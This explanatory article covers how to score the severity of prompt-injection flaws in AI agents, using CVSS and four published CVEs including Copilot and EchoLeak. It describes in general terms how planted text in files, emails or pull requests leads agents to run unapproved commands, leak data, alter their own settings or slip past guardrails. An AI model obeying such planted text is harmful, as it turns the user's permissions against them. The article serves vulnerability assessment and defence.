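# How to rate the severity of AI agent exploits whose demonstrated payload is harmless

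## What a harmless demonstration proves

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by running commands on a computer, sending email or browsing the web. Security researchers keep finding ways for an outsider to take control of such agents by planting text where the agents will read it. To prove that a method works, they usually make the agent do something harmless, such as open a calculator, and then report the flaw to the company that makes the agent. Someone must then decide how severe the flaw is, which is hard because the demonstration did no damage, but a criminal might have used the same flaw to copy everything on the machine. The rating influences which flaws system administrators fix first, how much the researcher earns and how prominently the press covers the flaw.

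### How planted text reaches an agent

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may well do so. The model cannot reliably distinguish the recruiter's request from the candidate's line, because it receives both as one run of text and only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word).

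The CV is a case of indirect prompt injection, where the instruction arrives in content that the agent reads. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) contrasts this with direct injection, where the attacker is the user and types the instruction into the ordinary interface. An indirect attacker plants it in data that the system may later pick up while serving someone who means no harm. All the attacker needs is somewhere to leave the text, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, database records and the responses of other programs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a contest with 41 scenarios built out of such places. The scenarios for agents that call a shop's or a hospital's tools used fields like customer reviews and messages, and those for agents that work a screen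 with mouse and keyboard used sidebars and advertisements. Fifteen scenarios concerned coding agents, which run commands and change code inside a software project.

Programmers have largely solved SQL injection, an older, similar-looking problem in which a visitor types database commands into a web form, by making the database treat all visitor input as data. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix and would rather regard them as "inherently confusable" deputies. (A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.) If that is right, the worst-case damage from an injection is whatever an attacker could do with the agent's tools. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports a similar view from Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer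 and can now set off a chain of real actions.

### The flaw, the exploit and the calculator

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in a product. An exploit is a method of using the flaw, and the payload is the part of the exploit that produces its visible effect. The payload is separate from the flaw, and whoever writes the exploit can often swap one payload for another. A proof of concept demonstrates that somebody can exploit the flaw. It needs a payload to produce a visible effect, but that payload can be harmless.

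The plainest example is *GitHub Copilot*, an August 2025 post on the security research blog Embrace The Red about GitHub's coding agent in Microsoft's programming editor. A developer, played by the researcher, asked Copilot about a source-code file that contained planted text. Copilot then ran a command that the developer had neither written nor approved, which opened a calculator on the screen.

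Exploit demonstrations have long opened the Windows calculator, which comes with every copy of Windows, appears visibly on screen, and can be closed without harm. The practice is so well established that Roth (2019), in *Suspicious Calculator Usage*, published a rule for security software that raises an alert when the calculator starts from an odd folder or with odd parameters, since a proof of concept has probably launched it. CraftedSignal's *Detection of Anomalous Windows Calculator Execution* (2026) describes a similar alert and notes that attackers also use the calculator for testing. Other demonstrations display an alert box or print an agreed word. Antivirus testers use the EICAR file, a short, harmless string that antivirus makers have agreed to flag as if it were malware.

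A box on a screen can also prove nothing. In a post on its developer blog, Microsoft (2023) criticized a report involving the Windows message box, whose finder had sent a program and two lines of instructions without explaining what the program attacked. In another post on the blog, Microsoft makes the general objection that it is no surprise when someone who already has code execution can gain code execution. So opening the calculator demonstrates a vulnerability only if the attacker had to cross a boundary they should not be able to cross. The Copilot case had such a boundary, because an outsider who can put text in a file should not be able to use it to run programs on the computer of whoever opens the file.

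### Why researchers keep the payload harmless

Researchers use harmless payloads partly because the rules for testing forbid them to go further. Microsoft requires people who test its online services to report a vulnerability as soon as they have identified it, and it prohibits using the flaw "beyond initial proof of concept". Prohibited actions include mapping the internal network, dumping secrets, running additional code and moving to other machines. A researcher who comes across someone else's data must stop, tell the company and delete the data. The rules leave more room for work on a researcher's own accounts and machines, where most demonstrations take place.

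Legal policy also encourages researchers to keep their demonstrations harmless. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. It defined good faith partly by whether the researcher worked in a manner "designed to avoid any harm". In its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, Microsoft similarly promises not to take legal action over research that follows its rules, but notes that it cannot bind third parties whose systems the research touches. Some researchers still worry about legal action. The Record covered a dispute in 2026 in which researchers read a Microsoft post as a legal threat. The company then said it had no intention of pursuing people for conducting or publishing security research, but made an exception for anyone who breaks the law and acts maliciously.

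In the same guidelines, Microsoft asks researchers to describe the impact of an issue they report, including how an attacker could exploit it. Researchers who aren't allowed to cause the harm therefore have to argue that it could happen, so a typical report contains a demonstration that opens the calculator app and a few paragraphs of reasoning. Whoever rates the flaw has to judge both the demonstration and the reasoning.

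### What the calculator leaves open

The Copilot calculator demonstration by itself proves that an outsider's text caused a command to run on the developer's machine. The evidence for this is good. Microsoft reproduced the result after the 29 June 2025 report and fixed the flaw that August. Embrace The Red credits Markus Vervier of Persistent Security, and apparently also Ari Marzuk, with finding the same flaw independently.

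A calculator window is not evidence that an attacker could copy files off the machine or keep access to it after the developer had closed the editor. One successful run also doesn't establish a success rate. This matters more for language models than for most software, because the same planted text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Embrace The Red tried a stealthier version of the Copilot attack that worked several times but was often very unreliable, and models often refused it. But the *Systematic Survey* cites tests of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code in which attacks succeeded 50 to 80 percent of the time. Some vendors require a success rate before they will treat a hijack as real. OpenAI (2026), for example, accepts reports of hijacked agents in its safety bounty programme only if the behaviour recurs at least half the time.

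Whether an attacker who can open a calculator can also steal data depends on the agent's permissions. NVIDIA notes that agents such as Cursor run commands with the same permissions as the signed-in user. If the permission that let Copilot start a calculator also covers other commands, the attacker could have read any file the developer can read, used passwords stored in those files and installed software. In a further demonstration in the same post, the hijacked Copilot agent downloads malware and connects the machine to a remote server that could then control it. According to The Stack, GitHub has since acknowledged that injection through Copilot's chat extension could lead to information theft and even arbitrary code execution (an attacker running any command at will).

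A prompt injection that works with a harmless payload might not work with a harmful one, a complication that older exploits mostly lack. Once an ordinary exploit gets its payload running, the processor executes it, whether it is a calculator or a password stealer. A prompt injection has to pass through the model and whatever checks surround it, and a model that agrees to open a calculator might refuse to upload private keys. NVIDIA's researchers found that such checks can be uneven. Cursor's guardrails blocked their direct attempt to inject a command through a GitHub issue, but the same agent then installed a malicious package from a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Checks can even help the attacker. In the talk that Poireault reported, Fogel described attacks that went more smoothly because the commands the attacker needed were already on allow-lists, the lists of commands that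 an agent may run without asking.

So launching the calculator is evidence that other commands subject to the same checks would also run. Whether a command that steals data would face the same checks depends on the product, and the vendor can usually judge that better than the researcher.

eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ended up opening a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere type commands into the developer's machine. A reverse shell is better evidence of control than a calculator, but it would be odd for a flaw's severity to depend on which of the two its finder chose to launch.

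### When the model only prints a word

Suppose a chatbot without tools reads a web page containing planted text and prints the word that the text asked for. This proves prompt injection, because the model followed an outsider's instruction. It doesn't support claims about running commands, because the chatbot has no permission to run any, so the inference from a calculator doesn't apply. The attacker can only change what the chatbot writes. That may still do damage if someone relies on the output, as the recruiter relies on the score, but the case for harm then depends on what the reader does with it.

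A chatbot may also claim to have run a program, and print plausible output, when it has run nothing. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* describes this as a hallucination in which the model "pretends to run arbitrary code", and lists it among the reports that typically earn no reward. The same list includes injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker. Opening a calculator is useful partly because the window is evidence from outside the model's own text, so the model cannot have made it up.

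### Three possible bases for a rating

Demonstrated impact is the harm that the proof of concept itself caused, which is close to zero for the Copilot calculator. Achievable impact is the harm that an attacker could realistically cause through the same flaw. Estimating it requires considering permissions, refusals, reliability and what the affected machines typically hold. A severity rating can be based on either kind of impact, so readers learn very little from being told that a score "reflects impact" unless they are also told which kind.

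Mechanism-based severity is a rating based on the kind of flaw and the control it gives, regardless of what the payload did. On this basis the Copilot flaw belongs with others that let an outsider run commands, and it would belong there even if the command had only printed the date. Mechanism and achievable impact will often lead to the same rating. They differ when, for example, an agent runs inside a sealed test environment with no network connection and nothing worth stealing, because an outsider who controls the commands there can do little with them.

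The CVE Program's public entry for the Copilot flaw, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), shows one way to record exploitation separately from technical impact. In an assessment added to the entry, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) marked exploitation as "none" and technical impact as "total".

### Who rates a flaw, and who uses the rating

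The researcher finds the flaw and reports it to the vendor, the company that makes the product. The vendor tries to reproduce it and decides how severe it is, often using a bug bar, a published table of severity ratings. A flaw that becomes public normally gets a CVE record. OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains that this is the single catalogue entry for one vulnerability, with its own number, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigns the number. Vendors often hold this role for their own products, and the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* give a CNA the first opportunity to assign numbers within its scope. In the Copilot case, Microsoft was both vendor and CNA.

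The entry can include a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to questions about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. Microsoft scored the Copilot flaw 7.8, which is in the High range.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the standards agency NIST runs, adds information to CVE records and used to add its own severity score to all of them. In April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely score records that the CNA had already scored, though anybody can request a separate score. NIST made the change because submissions had grown by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and they have kept growing since. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, cites a forecast of 96,000 records for the whole of 2026, but the count had already passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*.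 Under the new policy, the vendor's own rating of a flaw in an AI agent will more often be the only one in the database.

Administrators have far more flaws than they can fix, so they use severity to decide which to fix first. Abdullahi argues that they also need to know whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and how exposed their own systems are. Vendors use severity to set payments, and in Microsoft's Copilot programme a flaw rated Low earns nothing. Journalists also use severity terms. Cyber Security News' *GitHub Copilot RCE Vulnerability* called the Copilot flaw "critical", which in CVSS means a score of 9.0 or above.

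## How CVSS scores an exploit that did no harm

FIRST, a US non-profit organisation that helps teams that respond to computer security incidents, owns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The current rules are in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), but some scores still use the older *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*. Version 3.1 is easier to start with because anyone can work through its formula by hand.

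CVSS scores a flaw using multiple-choice questions called metrics. Every score needs the Base metrics, which describe the flaw itself and are usually answered by the vendor. Version 3.1 has eight Base metrics: five cover how the attack works and how far it reaches, and three cover harm. Optional metrics adjust the score for what attackers are currently doing and for one customer's systems. The answers are abbreviated and joined by slashes to form the vector string. For example, AV:L means "Attack Vector: Local". Anyone who publishes a score must also publish the string. For a harmless demonstration, the string is more useful than the number because it shows how much harm the analyst assumed.

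No metric in either version records what the demonstration did to the machine it ran on.

### How hard the attack is

Attack Vector describes where the attacker has to be. Its values range from Network, for attacks that can come from anywhere on the internet, through Adjacent and Local to Physical, for attacks that require touching the machine. Local also covers remote attackers who rely on someone else opening a malicious document. In the Copilot demonstration, the planted text was in a source-code file on the developer's machine, so Local is the natural choice.

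Attack Complexity is Low if the attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly and High if success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control. Privileges Required, the access an attacker needs beforehand, is None here because whoever wrote the text needed no account on the developer's computer. User Interaction is Required because the developer had to ask Copilot about the file.

Scope, the fifth metric, is Changed if the damage affects something that a separate access control system protects. FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 (2019) gives the example of a simple PDF reader that lets an attacker damage other files on the same computer. Scope is Unchanged there because the reader has no access control of its own. If Copilot is like the PDF reader, the first part of the string is AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U.

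Analysts must assume the attacker already knows about the flaw and the target's usual defences, so the score doesn't change if a skilled researcher needed several months to find the flaw.

### Which harm the analyst counts

The three impact metrics measure whether an attacker can read data (confidentiality), alter it (integrity) or stop the system working (availability). Each is rated High, Low or None. High normally means total loss, but losing a single item, such as an administrator's password, also counts if the consequences are direct and serious.

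An analyst who scored only the calculator window would find little impact. Nobody read any data, and the machine kept working. The exploit started a program the developer hadn't asked for, which might barely justify a Low rating for integrity.

In CVSS version 4.0, FIRST tells analysts to limit impact to "a reasonable, final outcome" that they are confident an attacker can bring about. Version 3.1 has the same rule. The analyst therefore has to estimate what an attacker could achieve, using the researcher's harmless payload as evidence. A payload that opens a calculator is good evidence that an outsider's commands run with the developer's permissions. Someone with that much control could read, change and delete the developer's files, so the confidentiality, integrity and availability metrics are all High.

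The word "confident" also limits what an analyst can count, as FIRST's 2019 guide shows with two stolen passwords. In the first case, a remote attacker sends a request to a web server and gets back the administrator's password. The analyst should count only the loss of confidentiality, because nobody has shown that the attacker can reach a place to log in. That flaw scores 7.5. In the second case, an ordinary user of a computer obtains its administrator's password. This attacker can log out and log back in as administrator, so all three impacts are High and the score is 7.8. Neither attacker has used the password yet. The impact ratings differ because only the second attacker is known to be able to log in with it.

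The guide's reasoning supports a High rating for an agent exploit when the demonstration shows commands running. It gives less support for that rating when the agent only prints a word and the reporter argues that it could probably also send email. The analyst would want to know whether the agent has an email tool and whether the planted text can trigger it.

Sometimes the researcher's argument depends on a second flaw, such as one that turns an ordinary user into an administrator. FIRST allows analysts to score such a chain by combining the easier entry of one flaw with the greater harm of the other. Analysts should also list each flaw and its score separately, so that readers don't mistake the chain's worst outcome for the outcome of the injection alone.

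CVSS scores only the access that an exploit adds. If an attacker could already read a file and the exploit lets them change it too, the analyst scores integrity and leaves confidentiality at None. Microsoft makes an equivalent objection to demonstrations by someone who can already run code. If only the developer can plant the text, opening the calculator gives them no new access, so the impact is None.

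FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) defines a reasonable worst case as what remains after the analyst discounts unlikely high-impact paths, and adds that this is "not a prediction of what will happen". Competent analysts can still disagree about which paths are too unlikely to count, particularly for a kind of product that has existed for only a few years.

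### The arithmetic

Each answer has a fixed weight in version 3.1. For the exploitability metrics the weights are 0.55 for Local, 0.77 for Low complexity, 0.85 for no privileges and 0.62 for required interaction. The formula multiplies them together with a constant:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83

A High impact has the weight 0.56, a Low impact 0.22 and no impact 0. With all three impacts High and Scope Unchanged:

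Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56)] = 5.87

The two parts add up to 7.71. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, which gives 7.8, the score Microsoft gave the Copilot flaw. If the impact part is zero, the whole score is zero, no matter how easy the attack is.

The table shows how the score moves when the analyst changes the answers. Each row differs from the first only in the way described.

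| Answers | Exploitability | Impact | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator case, all three impacts High | 1.83 | 5.87 | 7.8 | High |
| Confidentiality and integrity High, availability None | 1.83 | 5.18 | 7.1 | High |
| Only confidentiality affected, High | 1.83 | 3.60 | 5.5 | Medium |
| Only integrity affected, Low | 1.83 | 1.41 | 3.3 | Low |
| No impact | 1.83 | 0 | 0.0 | None |
| Network instead of Local | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.8 | High |
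| No user interaction | 2.52 | 5.87 | 8.4 | High |
| High attack complexity | 1.05 | 5.87 | 7.0 | High |

Scoring what the calculator did gives 3.3 or 0.0, while following the rule on achievable impact gives 7.8. No other disagreement in the table changes the score nearly as much. Changing the attack vector from Local to Network adds one point, and raising the attack complexity subtracts 0.8. Once two impacts are High, the third hardly changes the score, so there is little to gain from arguing over whether a hijacked agent could also crash the machine.

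Small differences in score deserve little weight. FIRST fitted the version 3.1 formula to experts' views of which combinations of metric values were Low, Medium, High or Critical, and accepted errors of up to half a point. A combination that the experts considered High can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

### Adjusting for attackers and for customers

Version 3.1 has three Temporal metrics, each of which multiplies the Base score by 1 or slightly less. For one of them, Exploit Code Maturity, the multiplier is 0.94 if the only available exploit is a proof of concept. This lowers a Base score of 7.8 to 7.33, which rounds up to 7.4. An official fix adds a multiplier of 0.95, which lowers the score to 7.0, still in the High range.

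CVSS uses "proof of concept" more narrowly than most people do, to mean code that doesn't work in every situation and that a skilled attacker might have to modify substantially. Code that works in most situations is Functional, with a multiplier of 0.97. The definition doesn't require the code to do damage, so a harmless payload doesn't lower the score further. An exploit that only opens a calculator could therefore count as Functional if it works on nearly every developer's machine, which would make the score 7.6.

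Environmental metrics let a customer replace the vendor's metric values with values for its own systems. In FIRST's example, a service normally runs with administrator rights, but one customer runs it with reduced rights and can lower all three impacts from High to Low. The same change lowers the calculator case from 7.8 to 5.3. A customer who runs the agent in a sealed test environment with nothing worth stealing might score it even lower.

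Some of the usual score adjustments don't suit agents well. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives an example in which putting a flawed network device behind a firewall lowers the flaw's score from 9.3 to 8.7. But a firewall that keeps strangers away from a server may not block a planted email, because the agent fetches the email itself. The guide recommends checking that a protection works before lowering a score because of it. Customers can usually achieve more by reducing the agent's permissions.

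Vendors rarely know enough about their customers to make these adjustments, and they normally publish only the Base score. The adjustments happen only if the customer makes them.

### What version 4.0 changes

Version 4.0 has eleven Base metrics. It drops Scope and has analysts rate harm separately for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and for subsequent systems, which are any others harmed. If a flaw in a virtual machine lets an attacker delete files on the computer that hosts it, the virtual machine is the vulnerable system and the host is a subsequent system. The vector string therefore shows where the analyst expected the damage, whereas version 3.1 recorded only one set of impacts, for whichever side was harmed more.

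A new metric, Attack Requirements, takes over part of Attack Complexity. Attack Complexity now covers only defences that the attacker must get around. Attack Requirements covers conditions that weren't created for security, such as a race condition, where the attack works only if it arrives at the right moment. FIRST made the split because evading a defence takes much more skill than repeating an attack until the timing is right, yet version 3.1 lowered the score equally for both. The new scoring tables still put high complexity and the presence of attack requirements in the same severity level, so an attack with either or both gets the same score, and only the vector string shows which apply.

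User Interaction now has three possible values. None means the attacker needs nobody's help. Passive means the victim's involvement is limited and involuntary, such as visiting a tampered website. Active means the victim does something specific and deliberate, such as dismissing a security warning.

Version 4.0 also calculates the score differently. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups. Experts compared the groups for severity, and a method borrowed from chess ratings turned their comparisons into a ranking. Five members of a committee of more than thirty then marked where Low, Medium, High and Critical should begin, and FIRST averaged their choices. With passive interaction and no harm to subsequent systems, the calculator case scores 8.5 under this method, compared with 7.8 under version 3.1. The start of the vector string shows which version was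 used, so readers can check it before comparing scores.

Exploit Maturity replaces the three Temporal metrics. Its values are Attacked, Proof-of-Concept and Unreported. Attacked applies once someone has reported an attack, even a failed one, or once tools exist that make the attack easier. Proof-of-Concept applies when exploit code is public but there are no reported attacks or such tools. A detailed write-up can also qualify, because FIRST's definition of proof-of-concept code includes technical details sufficient to demonstrate the flaw. So an exploit on a researcher's blog that only opens a calculator would typically count as Proof-of-Concept, and the customer could lower the score until someone reports a real attack.

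If nobody sets the Exploit Maturity metric in version 4.0, the score is calculated as if the value were Attacked. Version 3.1 has a similar default, since an unset Temporal metric leaves the score unchanged. A published version 4.0 Base score therefore rates a flaw that has only been used to open a calculator as if criminals were already exploiting it. According to FIRST's consumer guide, only three to five percent of CVEs have known exploits, so the assumption is wrong for most flaws. The default is deliberate because the Base score is meant as a starting point for customers who will look up the threat themselves, but it causes problems when they use that score as the final rating.

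### Questions that agents make difficult

FIRST's examples are mostly web servers, document readers and operating systems. Applied to agents, several of the questions have more than one defensible answer.

Planted text may hijack an agent on only six attempts out of ten. That is hard to rate as Low complexity under version 3.1, which requires repeatable success for that rating, but an attacker who can plant the same text in a thousand places doesn't need every attempt to work. Version 4.0 excludes the number of attempts from Attack Complexity. A chance failure fits better under Attack Requirements, where FIRST mentions attacks that may need several launches. If the model refuses because its maker trained it to resist injection, the attacker faces a defence, which belongs under Attack Complexity. A researcher often can't tell which of these caused a failed attempt, but either rating lowers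 the version 4.0 score by the same amount. In version 3.1, rating complexity High instead of Low lowers the score by 0.8 in the calculator case.

A user who asks an agent to summarise a web page takes part in the attack only in a very weak sense. In version 3.1, User Interaction is still Required, the same as for a user who clicks through three warnings. In version 4.0, Passive seems right, because the user is doing something ordinary and doesn't know that the page contains instructions. If the agent first asks for permission to run a command and the user agrees, the rating moves towards Active. None seems to fit an agent that reads incoming mail on a schedule without being asked, but FIRST also counts a process started by a user as participation, and a scheduled agent might be such a process. The choice matters more in version 3.1, where removing the interaction raises the calculator case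 from 7.8 to 8.4. In version 4.0, the same case scores 8.4 with active interaction, 8.5 with passive and 8.6 with none.

FIRST rates a flaw's Attack Vector as Local when a browser downloads a malicious document and the flaw is in the separate program that opens it, and as Network when the flaw is in the browser itself and the incoming data triggers it. A coding agent that reads a file already on the disk resembles the document program, while an agent that fetches a web page and follows instructions in it resembles the flawed browser. Many agents do both, so the same weakness in the same product could score 7.8 or 8.8 depending on which route the researcher demonstrated.

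The payload can even affect the choice of Attack Vector. In another of FIRST's examples, a local attacker tricks a program into sending sensitive data to a server. The analyst should choose Network because the attack needs a network connection to collect the data. Opening a calculator needs no connection, so an analyst who followed this example closely could score the same flaw as Local when one researcher used it to open a calculator and as Network when another used it to send out a file. That would contradict the idea that severity depends on what an attacker could do. The sensible remedy is to decide what an attacker could achieve before choosing the Attack Vector.

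To score an exploit, an assessor must decide which components belong to the agent. An agent typically consists of a model, the program around it and a set of tools, some of which other companies run. CVSS version 4.0 treats components as one system if one of them exists solely to serve the other. A search index built for a single agent would therefore be part of the agent. A company mailbox that people also use would not, so harm to it looks like harm to a subsequent system. But FIRST also describes an application that gives users restricted access to shared resources, and it finds no subsequent impact when an attacker abuses that access to reach more of them. An agent whose owner has connected it to the mailbox has such access, so harm to the mailbox may not count as subsequent impact either.

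The score also depends on the agent's own safeguards. The comparison with the PDF reader holds for an agent that inherits the user's permissions. An agent with its own rules about which folders it may touch is closer to another of FIRST's examples, a web application that confines its users to certain files. Breaking out of that confinement affects a subsequent system, and under version 3.1 it changes the Scope, which would raise the calculator case to 8.6. Adding a safeguard can therefore raise the score of a flaw that defeats it, which is reasonable because customers may have been relying on the safeguard.

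**Which permissions to assume.** The same agent may be able to read only one folder on one machine but control everything on another. If an attack needs a particular configuration, analysts should assume that configuration, provided it is reasonable. FIRST considers a configuration unreasonable if someone has deliberately switched off security features or ignored the vendor's documented advice. Suppose an agent asks for approval before each command, but users can turn the prompt off. Doing so disables a security feature, but it seems wrong to call this unreasonable if the vendor advertises the setting as a convenience and many customers use it. The answer may depend on the vendor's documentation, which gives the vendor some influence over how its own product is scored.

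FIRST's advice on scoring software libraries helps with this problem. A library is code that other programs incorporate, so whoever scores it cannot know how much power those programs will have. The analyst should assume the reasonable worst case, including high privileges, and state that assumption. Anyone scoring a particular product must then rescore the flaw using the facts about that product, and the score can be zero if the product never uses the faulty part. A language model is in much the same position as a library. The severity of its tendency to follow planted text depends on the product, which might give it a command line or only a chat window. If a vendor's products or versions differ, the vendor may publish several scores and explain each. If it publishes only one, it must use the highest.

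FIRST also lets others add new groups of metrics, as long as they don't change the existing definitions and formulas. OWASP's AIVSS is meant to address some of these gaps by adding an agent's properties to a CVSS score.

### When the details are missing

Many public descriptions of flaws are only a sentence or two long. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the database's analysts assume the worst wherever a description leaves a question open, and they give a record with no details a score of 10.0.

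NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Tenable Network Security, Inc. as of 08/27/2025* (2025) gives an example of this. Tenable, a security company, had scored one flaw's attack vector as Local and its availability impact as None. NVD scored the attack vector as Network, citing a "lack of available Information", and the availability impact as High. Under the version 3.1 formula, Tenable's ratings produce a score of 7.1 and NVD's produce 8.8. The extra 1.7 points did not come from any new information about the flaw. The policy is cautious, but it also means that a vendor who explains little may get a higher score from NVD than one who explains a lot.

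NVD also declines to score a vector string with no impact. CVSS allows such a string, which produces a score of 0.0, but under the CVE Program's definition a vulnerability must affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. A flaw that affects none of them should not have a CVE record. An analyst who scores only what a harmless demonstration did, and counts opening a calculator as no impact, must therefore conclude that there is no vulnerability to record, even though an outsider has run a program on someone else's computer.

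Both policies now affect fewer records because NIST adds no score of its own to most CVEs that vendors have scored, and since April 2026 it has routinely added details only to the CVEs it considers a priority. When a report lacks detail, the vendor will therefore usually decide what to assume, and it is not obliged to assume the worst. This may change, as Poireault (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* in August that NIST was asking the public how it should modernise the database.

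## Scores given to published agent exploits

Public CVE records give CVSS scores for the four flaws in the table below, each of which let an outsider take over an agent by planting text. Scorers generally rated what an attacker could achieve, even where the public demonstration only opened a calculator. They disagreed mainly about how the attack works and how far it reaches, so some rated two of the flaws High while others rated them Critical.

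### Four flaws and their scores

CVE-2025-53773 is the Copilot flaw behind the calculator demonstration. Microsoft fixed it on 12 August 2025 and published the record the same day. The CVE Program's entry lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, but Embrace The Red demonstrated the flaw in VS Code, a different Microsoft editor. An administrator searching the records for VS Code could miss it.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found that planted text could make the assistant leak data to an outsider without the user clicking anything. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, tags the product as an exclusively hosted service, meaning Microsoft runs it and customers have nothing to install. No fix date is given, but Microsoft noted that an official fix existed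 when it published the record on 11 June 2025.

Aim Labs also found CVE-2025-54135 in Cursor, a code editor built around an AI agent. Planted text could make the agent change its own settings and run commands without the developer's approval. SC Media's *Cursor flaw risks RCE from prompt injections on MCP server, researchers say* describes a proof of concept in which the text arrived through a connected outside service such as Slack. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Fixed Flaw Allowing Attackers to Run Commands* (2025) dates the fix to version 1.3, released on 29 July 2025, but the CVE record lists version 1.3.9.

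CVE-2026-26030 is a flaw in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated it on a hotel-search agent that its researchers had built, using a single prompt to open the calculator on the computer running the agent. Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* dates the fix to 10 February 2026, nine days before the record appeared.

| Flaw | Effect shown | Scorer | Impact answers | Attack answers | Score | Vendor's label | Fix date | What the score follows |
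|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | Calculator opened, then remote control of the machine | Microsoft | C:H/I:H/A:H | AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U | 7.8 | Important | 12 August 2025 | Achievable impact |
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | Data theft without a click | Microsoft | C:H/I:L/A:N | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C | 9.3 | Critical | By 11 June 2025 | Achievable impact, of the same kind as the effect shown |
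| EchoLeak | As above | NVD | C:H/I:N/A:N | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U | 7.5 | – | – | As above |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | Commands run without approval | GitHub | C:H/I:H/A:H | AV:N/AC:H/PR:L/UI:N/S:C | 8.5 (listed as 8.6) | High | 29 July 2025 | Achievable impact |
| Cursor | As above | NVD | C:H/I:H/A:H | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U | 9.8 | – | – | Achievable impact |
| Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-26030 | Calculator opened | GitHub | C:H/I:H/A:H | AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:C | 9.9 (listed as 10) | Critical | 10 February 2026 | Achievable impact |

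The two columns of answers together form the version 3.1 vector string, which lists the attack answers first. C, I and A at the start of an item stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and S:C means Scope is Changed. GitHub is listed as a scorer because it acted as the CNA for Cursor and Semantic Kernel. "High" for Cursor is the severity in GitHub's record. "Important" is a rating on Microsoft's own scale, one step below Critical, as shown in *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), a page on the Copilot flaw by the security company STAR Labs.

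### Whether the scores follow the demonstration

Semantic Kernel is the clearest case. Microsoft's public demonstration of the flaw only opened the calculator, yet the record lists all three impacts as High and Microsoft calls the flaw critical. If a scorer had counted only the calculator, as a Low impact on integrity, and kept the non-impact answers the same, the score would have been 5.0, which is Medium.

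However, the demonstration may have had little effect on the score. GitHub published the record on 19 February 2026, before Microsoft published its calculator demonstration on 7 May. The scorer could have worked out what an attacker could run from the faulty code alone.

The Copilot score also reflects a far greater impact than opening a calculator, but Embrace The Red went on to demonstrate remote control of the developer's machine. Microsoft may have considered that when it rated the impacts, so the record doesn't show how it would have rated the calculator alone.

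The EchoLeak demonstration leaked data, so it scores as a confidentiality loss whether the rater uses the demonstrated or the achievable impact. The size of the loss depends on what the assistant can read in a real company. Microsoft gave the same vector string as EchoLeak's to a later information disclosure flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists as Critical. That would make sense if Microsoft rates such leaks by what the product can reach rather than by what a researcher extracted.

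CISA's separate assessments fit the same pattern, currently listing exploitation as "none" and technical impact as "total" for all four flaws. CISA lists only EchoLeak as automatable. The change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA rated EchoLeak's technical impact as "partial" on 11 June 2025. The "total" rating dates from 14 June.

Exploit Code Maturity is one part of Microsoft's scoring that does concern the exploit itself. Microsoft set it to Unproven in both of its records, the value for flaws with no available exploit code or only a theoretical exploit. Together with the official fix, this lowers the Copilot score from 7.8 (High) to 6.8 (Medium). The score would have stayed High if Microsoft had counted the demonstration as a proof of concept. Unproven may have been right when Microsoft prepared the record, before Embrace The Red published the demonstration.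 But the CVE entry has linked to the demonstration since August 2025, and Microsoft left the value unchanged when it updated its part of the record in February 2026.

### The same calculator, two points apart

The Copilot and Semantic Kernel exploits both opened a calculator, and both have High ratings for all three impacts. Their scores differ by 2.1 points because of the other metrics. Starting from Copilot's 7.8, changing the attack vector from Local to Network gives 8.8. Removing the need for user participation raises the score to 9.8, and requiring the attacker to have some privileges lowers it to 8.8. Changing Scope from Unchanged to Changed then gives Semantic Kernel's 9.9.

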